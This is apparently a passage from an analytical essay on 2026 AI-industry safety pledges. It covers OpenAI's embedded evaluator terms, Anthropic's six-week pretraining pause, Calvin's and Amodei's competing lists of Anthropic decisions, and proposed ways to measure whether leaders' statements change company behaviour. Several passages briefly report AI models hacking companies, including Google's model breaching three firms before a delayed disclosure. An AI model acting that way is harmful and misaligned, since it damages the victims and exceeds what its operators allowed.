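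Outsiders can see most of what became of Altman's pledge because the parties have published many of their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what its staff will assess and under what conditions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. A reader can see how these terms differ from "employee-like access", but not how OpenAI handles each request for a document.

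Observers disagree about whether OpenAI would have admitted evaluators without the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". ITPro thought political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, and cited the company's reference to the White House Accord. The accord may explain why OpenAI admitted any evaluators at all, but it wouldn't explain access as wide as Altman promised, which OpenAI has yet to grant.

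The delay is the hardest of the four to judge. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining, in which case it might have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover to keep racing. That is a reasonable answer if the concern is an outright lie, but employees might see nothing worth reporting if Anthropic had described a gap already in its schedule as a pause.

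The staff transfers are some evidence that the pause wasn't just a natural gap between training runs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with no end date. Most came from the teams that train and run its models. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A company waiting for its next run to start wouldn't need to reassign people indefinitely. However, these figures come from Amodei, and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want more security staff.

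Nolan also reported rumours from the weekend before the essay that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims were overblown. The rumours probably don't explain the delay, because Anthropic had told investors about the delay a month earlier, although any work behind the rumours could be older.

That disclosure to investors is also why the table mentions lawsuits. If Anthropic had never planned to start pretraining in November, telling investors that it had postponed the run could have misled them. But if it had planned the run, postponed it and later changed its mind, the filing would still have been true when Anthropic made it. Securities law therefore protects outsiders better against a false announcement than against a real delay that the company later abandons.

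Adding up the good answers in each column would be misleading, because one weakness can outweigh them. The promise to pause looks strong as written, but Anthropic could rewrite it alone, and did. The delay was specific and didn't depend on rivals, but it changed nothing if the run was always going to start in January.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Anthropic's critics and its chief executive, Amodei, tried to settle arguments about the company's record by listing its actions. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and the company defended the bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied in a long post on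 X on 21 October.

Calvin's list, as thezvi gives it, had nine items. Four were about speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. The other five were the rewritten scaling policy, the separate compliance framework, the letter to Congress about Claude's hacking, the draft bill, and a remark after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

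Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that he said had been expensive for Anthropic and good for safety. They were its part in passing SB 53, its filters against biological weapons, its decision to hold back its Mythos models for months, his June essay on policy, its clash with the Pentagon, its support for limits on chip exports to China, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, its long risk reports, and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

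The exchange is a draw by count, but each man chose his own items, and neither had a full list of Anthropic's decisions that year. Some items also share a motive. The chip team and the computing deals both come from a plan to grow, and the export limits and the refusal to sell both come from a view about China.

An action is stronger evidence that a firm is careful the more likely careful firms are than careless ones to take it. Suppose, as in the earlier signalling example, that outsiders think there is a 0.3 chance that a firm is careful. If it does nine things that careful and careless firms are equally likely to do, the chance stays at 0.3. One act that careful firms are three times as likely as careless firms to perform raises it to 0.56. A second such act raises it to 0.79, but only if it came from a separate decision.

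Calvin's four items on speed are weak evidence by this test, because a company that sincerely believes it must lead in order to raise standards would buy as much computing power as one that only wants to win. Amodei also called them ordinary business and said they came before his call for a slower pace. They do matter to whether Anthropic has slowed down, but contracts signed after 12 September, the date of his first essay on pacing, would be better evidence. The remark about second place is only talk. The letter is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic told Congress something convenient that it later walked back, though an honest company can also misjudge an incident early on.

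The changes to Anthropic's policies are easier to check, because anyone can read the texts and see that the company removed a promise that would have bound it. But a sincere company might want the flexibility that Amodei defended as much as an insincere one would, so the changes are better evidence of how far Anthropic has committed itself than of what it believes.

The draft bill is probably Calvin's best item, because Anthropic wrote it for a few congressional offices rather than to impress the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two members of Congress, and might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, and promised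 to revise the part that would override state laws. He said the draft aimed to let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, pointed out that circulating a bill shows what you are asking for, even if it isn't your ideal.

By 30 November Amodei was writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The criticism may well have changed what he said. The next draft would show whether it changed what Anthropic asks of Congress, but the public may not see that draft unless it leaks, as the earlier one did.

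On Amodei's side, the biological filters are the strongest evidence of a commitment. They make Anthropic's product less useful whenever they block a legitimate researcher, and customers can see the refusals. If he is right that competitors advertise looser limits, then companies facing much the same risk of scandal have chosen differently, which suggests that strict filters aren't just what any prudent company would install.

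The Pentagon clash also passes this test. In February, Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, so it had business to lose. Two days later, Ma reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (2026) that Amodei would not compromise on the company's "red lines". But the clash is poor evidence of whether Anthropic would slow down, because the company gave up its promise to pause in the same month.

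Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos is partial evidence of a commitment. Amodei says Anthropic had these models in February, did not release them generally until June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. A careless company might also have waited, for fear of blame. thezvi believed that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of the nine cases, in ways the public couldn't see, but didn't say which ones.

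Supporting SB 53, or at least taking a wider stance on safety, hurt Anthropic politically. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere, though they could have had a commercial motive as well.

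The other items on Amodei's list are less useful. Limits on chip exports and on sales to China lose Anthropic money and goodwill, but the export limits also hold back Chinese competitors, so a company with no interest in safety might support them. His June essay was only a statement, and the risk reports are valuable mainly because they help others check the company. The stock contribution may be very large, but a rich and careless company could make the same one.

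The strongest items on the two lists are compatible. Those on Amodei's list are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money or risk political attack for a principle, while those on Calvin's are evidence that it prefers to decide for itself when to do so.

### How could researchers measure the effect of a statement?

Researchers could avoid hand-picked lists by registering each statement within a few days, before anyone knows what the company will do. The entry would record the answers to the seven questions and the acts that would count as following through. For Amodei's November essay, Anthropic might have to hold off pretraining until at least January, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and keep the transferred staff in their new jobs for six months.

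To estimate what would have happened without the statement, the researchers could ask a panel of forecasters every month when each company will start its next large training run and release its next model. A run that starts in January would count as delayed if the last forecast before an executive's speech gave mid-November as the most likely start, but not if it gave January. However, forecasters outside the companies might be wrong by months, and then the researchers couldn't use their forecasts to detect a delay of six weeks.

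An outsider can then compare companies whose leaders called for a slower pace with companies whose leaders didn't, using several years of records from before the statements. If the two groups were already diverging, the statements didn't start the divergence. Timing is little help in assessing the September 2026 calls, because the four largest laboratories endorsed a slowdown within nine hours of one another.

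Incidents also complicate the comparison. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September 2026. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supported a slower pace. Zuckerberg hadn't supported a general slowdown, but Meta still delayed a model. One case can't establish much, but it suggests that a company may delay a model after an incident without any public call for restraint.

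Suppose that, after an incident, companies whose leaders call for a slowdown delay their next model by eight weeks on average, and companies whose leaders say nothing delay by six. The calls could account for about two weeks of the delay, or less if the companies that spoke had worse incidents. Researchers would need to rate each incident's severity without knowing what the company said afterwards.

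They would also need to know when each incident happened, when the company found out and when it told the public. Google's model hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace about a week before the disclosure, four months after the hack. Whether the date of the hack or the disclosure matters for judging his statement depends on when Google's leaders learned of the hack.

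Researchers can't randomly assign executives to give speeches, but they could randomise the pressure that follows. They might collect 60 dated promises from many companies and arrange for campaigners to publicise a random half of them shortly before the deadlines. If companies kept more of the publicised promises, the publicity was probably the reason. With so few promises, though, even a result of 20 out of 30 kept against 12 out of 30 could be chance, though only barely. The experiment would measure the effect of holding companies to their statements rather than the effect of the statements themselves.

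Outsiders lack much of the data they need, including companies' training schedules from before their leaders spoke, a consistent record of how many people work on safety, and figures for how each company divides its computing power. They also seldom see the drafts that lobbyists send to legislators. Speed is slightly easier to study. METR has measured Anthropic's progress, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. But the two companies' figures measure different things.

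To fill the most important gap without revealing its plans to competitors, a company could give an embedded evaluator the intended start date of each large training run and let the evaluator publish that date after the run ends. METR's team at Anthropic may already have enough access to keep such a record. None of the four organisations at OpenAI has that task under its published terms.
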